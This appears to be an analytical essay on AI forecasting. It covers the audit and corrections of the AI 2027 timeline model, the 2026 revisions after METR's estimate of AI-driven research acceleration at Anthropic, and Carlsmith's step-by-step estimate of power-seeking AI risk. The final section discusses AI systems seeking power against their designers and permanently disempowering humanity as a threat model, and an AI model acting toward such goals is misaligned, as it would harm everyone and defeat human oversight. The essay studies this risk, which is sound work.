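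4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The starting time horizon appears nowhere in the sum. As a curve, with *t* in months, the assumption is

time horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58)

After 45 months the bracket is negative. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the answer was a complex number.

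A Reddit user had already tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs don't assume that doubling times shrink.

A simplified calculation shows why the change made so little difference to the shrinking case. The next table gives the months needed to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold, counting a year as 2,000 hours of work and ignoring any help from AI with the research.

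| Each doubling is shorter by | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds | Infinite time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 234 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 84 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 | 30 |

Lowering the starting point by a factor of sixty billion delays the predicted date by more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if the doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

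Six months after the audit, the AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under this rule, the first doubling in the Reddit test takes about 16 years, and AI reaches a 15-minute time horizon after about 160 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had suggested a different fix in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He agreed that the nanosecond result showed something was wrong, but thought the doubling times should not start shrinking until AI can do tasks lasting several minutes.

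Either repair works, so the test doesn't discredit a forecast that starts from 15 minutes. But it does show how little some of the other inputs matter. Lifland's threshold for what a superhuman coder must be able to do is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, yet in the 10% case this delays the result by less than 8 months. With a constant doubling time, the same difference would delay it by more than two years. Lifland and Jurkovic got similar dates partly because they used the same curve.

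titotal also objected that the authors had fixed the 10% in every run, without giving a range or explaining the choice. Lifland had in fact added a range in an update in May, which moved the median by only one month. Uncertainty on both sides of 10% largely cancels out in the median. A different central value would matter much more, as the table shows, and the authors had little basis for choosing one.

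### Is there any evidence for the curve?

METR had measured only eleven AI systems. titotal fitted two curves to those points, the AI 2027 model's shrinking-doubling curve and one of titotal's own that also grows faster than exponentially. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data about equally well. By 2030, however, the AI 2027 curve gives an infinite time horizon, while titotal's gives a few months.

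titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. The fastest reaches both authors' thresholds in mid-2026. METR's own constant doubling time reaches Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. In the slowest, progress levels off and AI never reaches either. titotal endorsed none of them. Zvi replied that everyone knew you could draw many curves through the data, and that the authors were also using other evidence. That is fair, but it means the case for the shrinking curve depends on the other evidence.

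Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew one of their original arguments because it supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after the main part of its training, and Grok 3 after one. They took this as a reason to expect faster growth. But if early models existed long before their release dates, more time passed between early and recent models than a graph of release dates shows, so progress has been slower than it looks.

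The AI Futures Project now relies mainly on two other arguments. The first is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a constant doubling time never produces one. The second is that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error-correction, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new specialist knowledge. After the debate, the authors thought they should have given the case in which doubling times shrink a probability above 45%.

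These are reasonable arguments that the doublings will shrink eventually, but they give much less guidance about the next few years, which the forecast depends on. The authors acknowledge that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end. Lifland also estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. The estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the one before when comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% less when comparing weeks with years. By Lifland's own intuition, the 10% curve was too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones.

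### The benchmark and the graph

The write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method included a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal read the code and found that the simulation never used the curve. It used a range entered by each forecaster instead. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and they clarified the text. They later agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and removed it.

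titotal had overstated this complaint. The first version of the audit said that the write-up left out the typed-in ranges and called this a falsehood. They were in a table that titotal had missed, and titotal corrected the post and apologized. titotal also withdrew a claim that only a superintelligence could do a thousand-year task, after readers pointed out that some existing software took a thousand person-years to write.

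AI 2027 was right to assume a maximum RE-Bench score, which it set at 2.0, because a guess based on what people have achieved is better than a fit that contradicts it. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already, at about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0. titotal didn't believe this result either, and presented it to show that you can't tell from past scores where such a curve will flatten.

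The *AI 2027* website also showed a graph of rising time horizons that the model had not produced. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The graph put the latest AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve appear to fit better. Kokotajlo and Alexander, who wrote the text of the story, both shared versions of the graph and said that new results from OpenAI's models seemed to support it.

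The authors apologized and later found another mistake, in the code that drew the curve. They also argued that the graph had understated their case, because it showed faster growth in 2025 than the model's typical run, so new results that landed on the graph's curve were ahead of the model. This may be true, but nobody had compared the results with the model when Kokotajlo and Alexander cited them, although readers thought they were seeing the model pass a test.

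### A bug worth nine months

titotal's most consequential finding came from running the model backwards. The authors assumed that AI was already making AI research slightly faster and would speed it up much more as it approached the superhuman coder. titotal extended their equation into the past and found that progress in 2025 should have been 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%.

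titotal concluded that the equation was bad. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that they hadn't looked closely at this part of the audit and probably wouldn't, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. When they did look, they found a bug. In a typical run, research starts at 1.1 times its normal speed and reaches 8.5 times at the superhuman coder. The halfway value should have come from averaging the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, but the code averaged the speeds themselves. Both calculations use the geometric mean, the square root of the product.

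- Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times normal speed
- In the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times normal speed

Fixing this delayed the median of the time-horizon method by about nine months and made the shrinking-doubling curve fit the past much better, though the authors attributed the better fit largely to luck. Zvi had accepted that titotal was technically correct about the speed-up, but thought it wasn't worth designing the superexponential curves to match the past. Even so, the nine-month delay is a strong argument for checking the model.

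titotal wasn't the only outsider to improve the model. Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired the changes in Lifland's May update, about five weeks after publication. The largest was a better treatment of how software research gets harder over time, which delayed the time-horizon median by 13 months. The authors paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. Along with some smaller corrections of the authors' own, fixing everything moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

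The authors considered such corrections normal in a young field and still called their forecast the least bad available. Zvi thought the criticisms changed the dates but not the basic picture, in which AI speeds up AI research and longer tasks become easier to master. A later date wouldn't have satisfied titotal, whose main complaint in the audit was that neither strong theory nor a good match with past data supported the model. The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt the model and started its simulations in 2012, so that users can compare them with what happened.

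### Who could have found the faults?

The economist Tyler Cowen said the episode supported his view that warnings about AI need traditional peer review. Zvi disagreed: "This is the peer! This is the review!" Two outsiders found serious problems within three months, and the authors thanked them, paid them and corrected the model. A journal might well have taken longer, and its reviewers might not have run the code.

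But nobody raised titotal's objections during the earlier, private review. The authors said that hundreds of people reviewed the story. They sent the timeline write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, but Lifland thinks almost none of them looked at it. The authors asked the FutureSearch forecasters for estimates of the inputs, not criticism of the equations. Lifland estimated that the timeline model took about 5% as much work as the story.

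Public review also came after most of the publicity. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and examined it only because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. A less famous model with the same faults might never have been audited.

The simulation was only about 300 lines long, but reading it took programming skill, some mathematics and a lot of spare time. Even people with the skills could miss the problems. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal's audit, was written by somebody who had run the code before the audit appeared. They set the probability of the shrinking-doubling curve to about zero because they distrusted it, but they didn't notice how strange it was and missed several other faults.

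titotal suspected that the story spread because it combined compelling fiction with research that looked rigorous. The authors answered that the story went viral and the model didn't, and that their front page described forecasting superhuman AI as an impossible task. Neither side had evidence about how many readers trusted the story because of the supplements. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the timeline forecast saying that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement. By then, most of its early readers had come and gone.

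### Should anyone have acted on it?

titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

Lifland replied with the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career, so it is a worse choice if AI will soon transform the job market. Someone who enrols because they think AI forecasts are too speculative is acting as if advanced AI is far away. Lifland agreed that plans should be robust, but thought people need rough probabilities to know what their plans should be robust against. Extreme uncertainty could mean giving advanced AI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, or it could mean taking AI company executives' short timelines somewhat seriously, and these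 views call for very different plans.

*The practical value of flawed models* adds that most people are doing almost nothing about AI, so the few who respond to a forecast may be behaving more sensibly. Its author looked for examples of people acting on *AI 2027* and thought that saving less or delaying having children for a few years was a fair hedge. The author doubts that a robust plan exists for AI policy. Working with the current government immediately might be best if advanced AI is a few years away, but building expertise first makes more sense if it is 30 years away. A compromise could be poor in both cases.

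One commenter on the audit considered the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's worse than having no model at all. The commenter thought the same of a paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another commenter, Gregory Lewis, read titotal's advice as a case for using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight.

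Whether the errors mattered to someone's decision depends on how likely advanced AI had to be before they would change their plans. A person who would act on a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would have acted under both the April model (55%) and the corrected one (30%). Lifland thought the chance stayed above 10% even without the shrinking doublings, given the rest of the model. But a person who would leave a degree only if such an AI was more likely than not would have left under the April model and stayed under the corrected one.

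All of these figures also assume that current methods are enough. One AI safety researcher, commenting on the authors' reply, thought it more likely than not that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough. Someone who gave even odds that a superhuman coder also needs a breakthrough, and didn't expect that breakthrough by 2027, would have to cut the corrected 30% to 15%.

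## What happened when the revised model met the evidence of 2026?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model that titotal had criticized with a new one, the AI Futures Model. The project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The last revision followed evidence that AI was speeding up AI research far more than the model had predicted.

### Coding, taste and self-improvement

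The model follows a leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when this would happen, the December version extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon each author guessed was necessary. It adjusted the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling takes less time than the last. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's work disliked the last adjustment, reasoning that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI could outdo any one person without its time horizon becoming infinite.

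The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the best human researcher and makes the human research staff obsolete. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, and slowly if researchers are still waiting for compute to run their experiments.

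In the third stage, AI improves itself towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project measures progress by how many times faster AI makes software research. In the new model's median case, each doubling of that figure would take 20% longer than the one before if better research taste alone drove it. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time. Ten doublings would take 26 times as long as the first in the new model's median case, and 3.2 times as long in the old model. The AI Futures Project was far from sure of this, and the doublings got shorter in 38% of its simulations. The new model also lets the company's supply of compute grow, so AI can reach superintelligence even when the doublings lengthen.

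### Five years from remodelling

With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if they stayed constant. The new model predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the gap of about five years between the January 2027 and December 2031 predictions.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
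| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from seeing time horizons grow more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from the authors thinking harder about how research works. They lowered their estimate of how much AI helps early on. Half of that reduction came from fixing a bug they found through titotal's audit, and the other half came from a less optimistic assumption about how that help grows. They also corrected the assumption that software progress never gets harder.

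Kokotajlo's all-things-considered forecast kept the model's median of late 2029 but gave more probability to both early and late dates. He put a 9% chance on "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, although his intuition was that the story in *AI 2027* would happen a year or two late. He also mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, which readers could not examine. Lifland chose a later date than the model's because he had done the same with the old model and was glad he had.

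### Scoring the story

By February 2026, enough time had passed to compare the *AI 2027* story with events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the story's year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to 75% with data up to July.

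The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the story predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph on the *AI 2027* website. On the same measurements, the forecast could therefore look on schedule or about 50% too fast, depending on which comparison is used.

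AI's speed-up of software research was well behind the forecast, but this finding rested more on Lifland and Kokotajlo's judgement than on measurement. They had lowered their estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was similar to their old one for the start. The same quantity would cause the trouble in November.

### The revisions of April and August

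In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the *q1 2026 timelines update*, METR had released a new version of its measurements, and recent AI systems had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

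A simplified calculation suggests that the lower requirement had more than a minor effect. It assumes that the time horizon starts at one hour, that its doubling time is constant, and that a year counts as 2,000 hours of work. The faster doubling alone brings the date forward by 19 months, the lower requirement alone by 9, and the two together by 25. The date in the full model moved by less than 25 months.

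Lowering the requirement was reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its time horizon suggested. But Opus 4.6 also affected the forecast as a new point on METR's trend. Nobody could say how much more the forecast should have changed because the model was impressive, or how much Kokotajlo would have raised the requirement if it had been disappointing.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and that people disagreed strongly about whether doubling times would shrink, which could change the forecast date enormously. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on extending the growth of AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on extending coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.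 Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather use coding uplift if he had the data, so they didn't invent this method to defend a forecast date.

A simple version of the uplift method needs three inputs. It assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain is the speedup minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The other two rows below use the same formula with different evidence.

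| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times (average in a survey of Anthropic staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 times (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was a compromise between two bad measurements. METR thought its own study understated uplift, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff surveys probably overstate it. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed.

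Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates. The three methods use different data, but the same people picked the inputs for all of them. They said they had tried not to look at the results while picking them, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model first. They acknowledged that they might still have subconsciously steered towards what they already believed.

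| Forecast of an Automated Coder | Model's output | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median late 2030 | Median mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median late 2029 | Same median, wider range |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Median December 2027 | Median November 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 70% by January 2030 | 60% by January 2030 |

Lifland's final median in August was January 2030, again later than the model's. The dates by which the three authors gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder all fell in the first half of 2027, but the dates by which they gave a 90% chance ranged from April 2030 (Kokotajlo) to October 2070 (Lifland). They clarified that these dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Only some of them had assumed this in their earlier forecasts, so the August medians aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

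### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

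The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

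METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", and thought other factors had contributed more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

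METR saw private information that would have been useful to a forecaster in August. That month, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

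### The 4% result

On 10 November, five days after METR published its figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that those figures implied AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's August inputs, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The *AI 2027* story reaches that level five months later than Anthropic apparently did.

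The figure of 1.7 is easy to approximate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9. Adding 80% of that, or 0.72, to the original speed of 1 gives about 1.7. The result depends heavily on METR's two estimates.

| Current pace, compared with before | If AI caused 50% of the extra | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 times | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
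| 3 times | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the top two rows would hardly have surprised him. The evidence against the model is therefore strong if METR's central figures are right, but quite weak if the true figures are at the low end of METR's range.

Progress has also sped up before with little help from AI. Epoch AI's index accelerated by almost as much in 2024, when companies started training reasoning models. Kokotajlo argued in December that this earlier speed-up came from a kind of training that companies couldn't keep expanding at the same pace, and he thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. METR's staff were persuaded that the latest acceleration was different, but by evidence that others haven't seen.

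### Keeping only the runs that fit

For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and input ranges and selected the simulated histories in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimates. For example, if 300 of 10,000 runs reach a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026, those 300 show which combinations of inputs could have led there and what would happen next. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the selected runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because the speed-up in runs that reached 1.7 had usually grown even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

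Filtering keeps the equations, so it can't repair a mistake in them. It also makes the result depend on how the authors linked the inputs. They had specified that fast progress in AI coding tends to come with fast progress in research taste. Selecting runs with a large speed-up therefore also selects runs with good taste, and in the typical surviving run AI matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. People can at least test this. Halstead had mentioned preliminary results in August that put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

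Another problem is that conditioning on a speed-up of 1.7 treats METR's uncertain estimate as an observation. The model initially gave smaller speed-ups a much higher probability. If METR's estimate could easily be too high, a forecaster should also keep many of the runs near 1.3, which would move the date later.

The authors didn't rely on the filtered model alone.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
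|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain from AI per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

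A toy model by Davidson also pointed to 2027, if AI can keep accelerating its own software without more chips. Most of these methods depend on data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given even odds of one before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change, warned that they might have made errors because they published quickly, and asked for corrections.

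### Why was the model too slow?

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the equations but reached no strong conclusion. One leading candidate was a change to how the model treats coding by AIs that are close to being Automated Coders. That would fit the model's history, because in December they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helps before full automation, which accounted for two of the five years of delay, and November's evidence suggested that this help was now much larger than they thought. They still had good reason to fix the bug, because the old code didn't do what they intended, even if its higher numbers turn out to be closer to the truth.

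Cotra's post estimates how much AI must speed up researchers to double overall progress. Overall progress comes from computing as well as software, so if AI doubles it by improving software alone, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If researchers and computing for experiments matter equally, researchers must work at the square of that rate, or four to nine times their old speed. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help from AI every month to keep up the pace. Cotra estimated a speed-up of about 10, with a lot of uncertainty, and noted that Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

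In August, Kokotajlo had used 2 for coding, while the staff survey gave 4. Coding is only part of research, and Cotra's 10 can't confirm METR's estimate, because it is based on that estimate and an assumed equation. But if METR's estimate is roughly right, Kokotajlo discounted what the staff told him too heavily. He had good reasons to discount it, and one of the best was that METR itself doubted such surveys.

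### Did the authors overreact?

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who defended the *AI 2027* model against parts of titotal's audit, agreed with the direction of the November update but not its size. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He pointed out that when progress is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can change the date dramatically.

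Mowshowitz also thought people should have changed their views months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this kind of acceleration, so he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he conceded that someone who looked only at released models could explain the scores by a single jump. Unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't see, ruled that out and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

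A rough check on the charge of moving too slowly is whether the direction of the revisions was predictable. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. If each had been equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in eight, so it only hints at underreaction.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguished two conclusions that people were conflating. He argued that METR's findings, taken at face value, were strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, since it was both closer to doing so and improving faster than he had thought. He considered them only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, because METR had measured the size of the speed-up, while continued acceleration depends on whether each improvement makes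 the next one come sooner.

### Did numbers drive beliefs?

In December, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later because the forecasting model gave a later date than he did. If the November forecast is right, his intuition had been more accurate than the model. By August his median was back in 2027. Over the preceding year, he had lowered one requirement because an AI model impressed him and chosen another input by weighing evidence he distrusted. A critic could fairly suspect that his beliefs had influenced these choices and brought the forecast back to where it started. But the fast time-horizon trend did continue, and that alone would have made the forecast dates earlier.

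The November failure is better evidence for writing numbers down. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, but that is hard to score. Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than 4%, so everybody could see that something was wrong with the inputs, the equations, or METR's estimate, and the December breakdown suggested where to start looking.

Readers can download the model and change every input, but they can't check the observation that exposed its failure. The 1.7 comes from a guess of about 80%, made by a few people who saw evidence that Anthropic won't release. If that guess is too high, the authors have corrected a model that was less wrong than they think. The filtered runs, which are the most aggressive version of the correction, have a median of February 2027. That is only two months away, so this version will soon be tested.

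## Does splitting a catastrophe into steps clarify the risk or distort it?

New evidence can emerge within months to test a forecast of when AI will arrive, as it had by April 2026 for forecasts from the December 2025 AI Futures Model. People who dispute a forecast of catastrophe have to argue about the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, because they can't get such evidence that quickly. The most discussed example is the 2021 report in which Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

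Carlsmith's report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans to reach their objectives, and understand what they would gain from power over people. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
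| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power against their designers' wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

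The chance of all six is the product of these numbers:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that skip a step. His estimate of the risk ranged from 1% or less with his low-end inputs to about 40% with his high-end ones.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, without giving a reason or saying which steps had changed. Raising each of the first five by 6 to 12 points would be enough to double the total, but so would raising the third alone from 40% to 80%. Those are very different changes of mind, and readers can't tell from the note whether he made either.

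### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own numbers and published a dozen of the reviews. The reviewers included Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosopher David Wallace, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was fairly new to the subject. The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

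| | AI possible | Incentives | Safe AI much harder | Major damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
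| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, about two million times Thorstad's total. Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agreed about when AI will be possible and whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but they differed 750-fold on whether safe AI is much harder to build and 190-fold on disempowerment. Those last two steps account for about four-fifths of the gap, measured in factors of ten.

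Reviewers' numbers sometimes revealed a disagreement that they had played down in writing. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) named two main disagreements with Carlsmith. He thought people would find it easier to stop misbehaving AI, and that losing control would be less likely to amount to a catastrophe. Each roughly halved his estimate of the total risk. But he also gave a lower probability that the kind of AI Carlsmith describes will be possible by 2070, and this cut his estimate by a factor of 2.6, more than either disagreement he had named. Carlsmith's report relies on other research for that step instead of arguing for it, and reviewers' probabilities for it ranged from 10% to more than 99%.

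Garfinkel's written comments matched his numbers more closely. In his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that he was least convinced by the discussion of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power helps them reach it. That idea matters most for the third step, where his number was furthest below Carlsmith's.

Two people could also give a step the same number but mean different things by it. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third step, but he said most of that probability was for AI that was only subtly misaligned, meaning slightly off from what its designers wanted. Carlsmith had something more dangerous in mind. Garfinkel gave the disempowerment step 30%, though he wasn't sure what would count as disempowerment and asked whether a society run by computer emulations of human minds would qualify.

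### Why multiplying can make the answer too low

Critics at MIRI worried more about multiplying the probabilities than about any single number, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who wants to seem reasonable may avoid probabilities near 100%, which lowers the total further with each step. Six steps at 80% each give a total of about 26%, while six at 60% give about 5%. Carlsmith's own total is equivalent to six steps at 61% each.

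People may also fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world each of six steps has a 90% chance, and in a careful one 30%. A forecaster who considers any step by itself should say 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 5%. The correct chance of all six is 27%, nearly all of it from the careless world. Each step that happens makes it more likely that the world is careless, so the chance rises from 60% for the first step to 75% for the second, 84% for the third and almost 90% for the last.

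A doubt about the whole argument can also distort the total. It should lower the total once, but someone who cuts each of the six probabilities by a tenth lowers it by almost half. Carlsmith had two such doubts. He had a general sense that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI with already shared his concern. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities but did not say how much difference this made.

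Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the steps doesn't. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive to use. For this reason, Carlsmith described the product of his probabilities as a lower bound.

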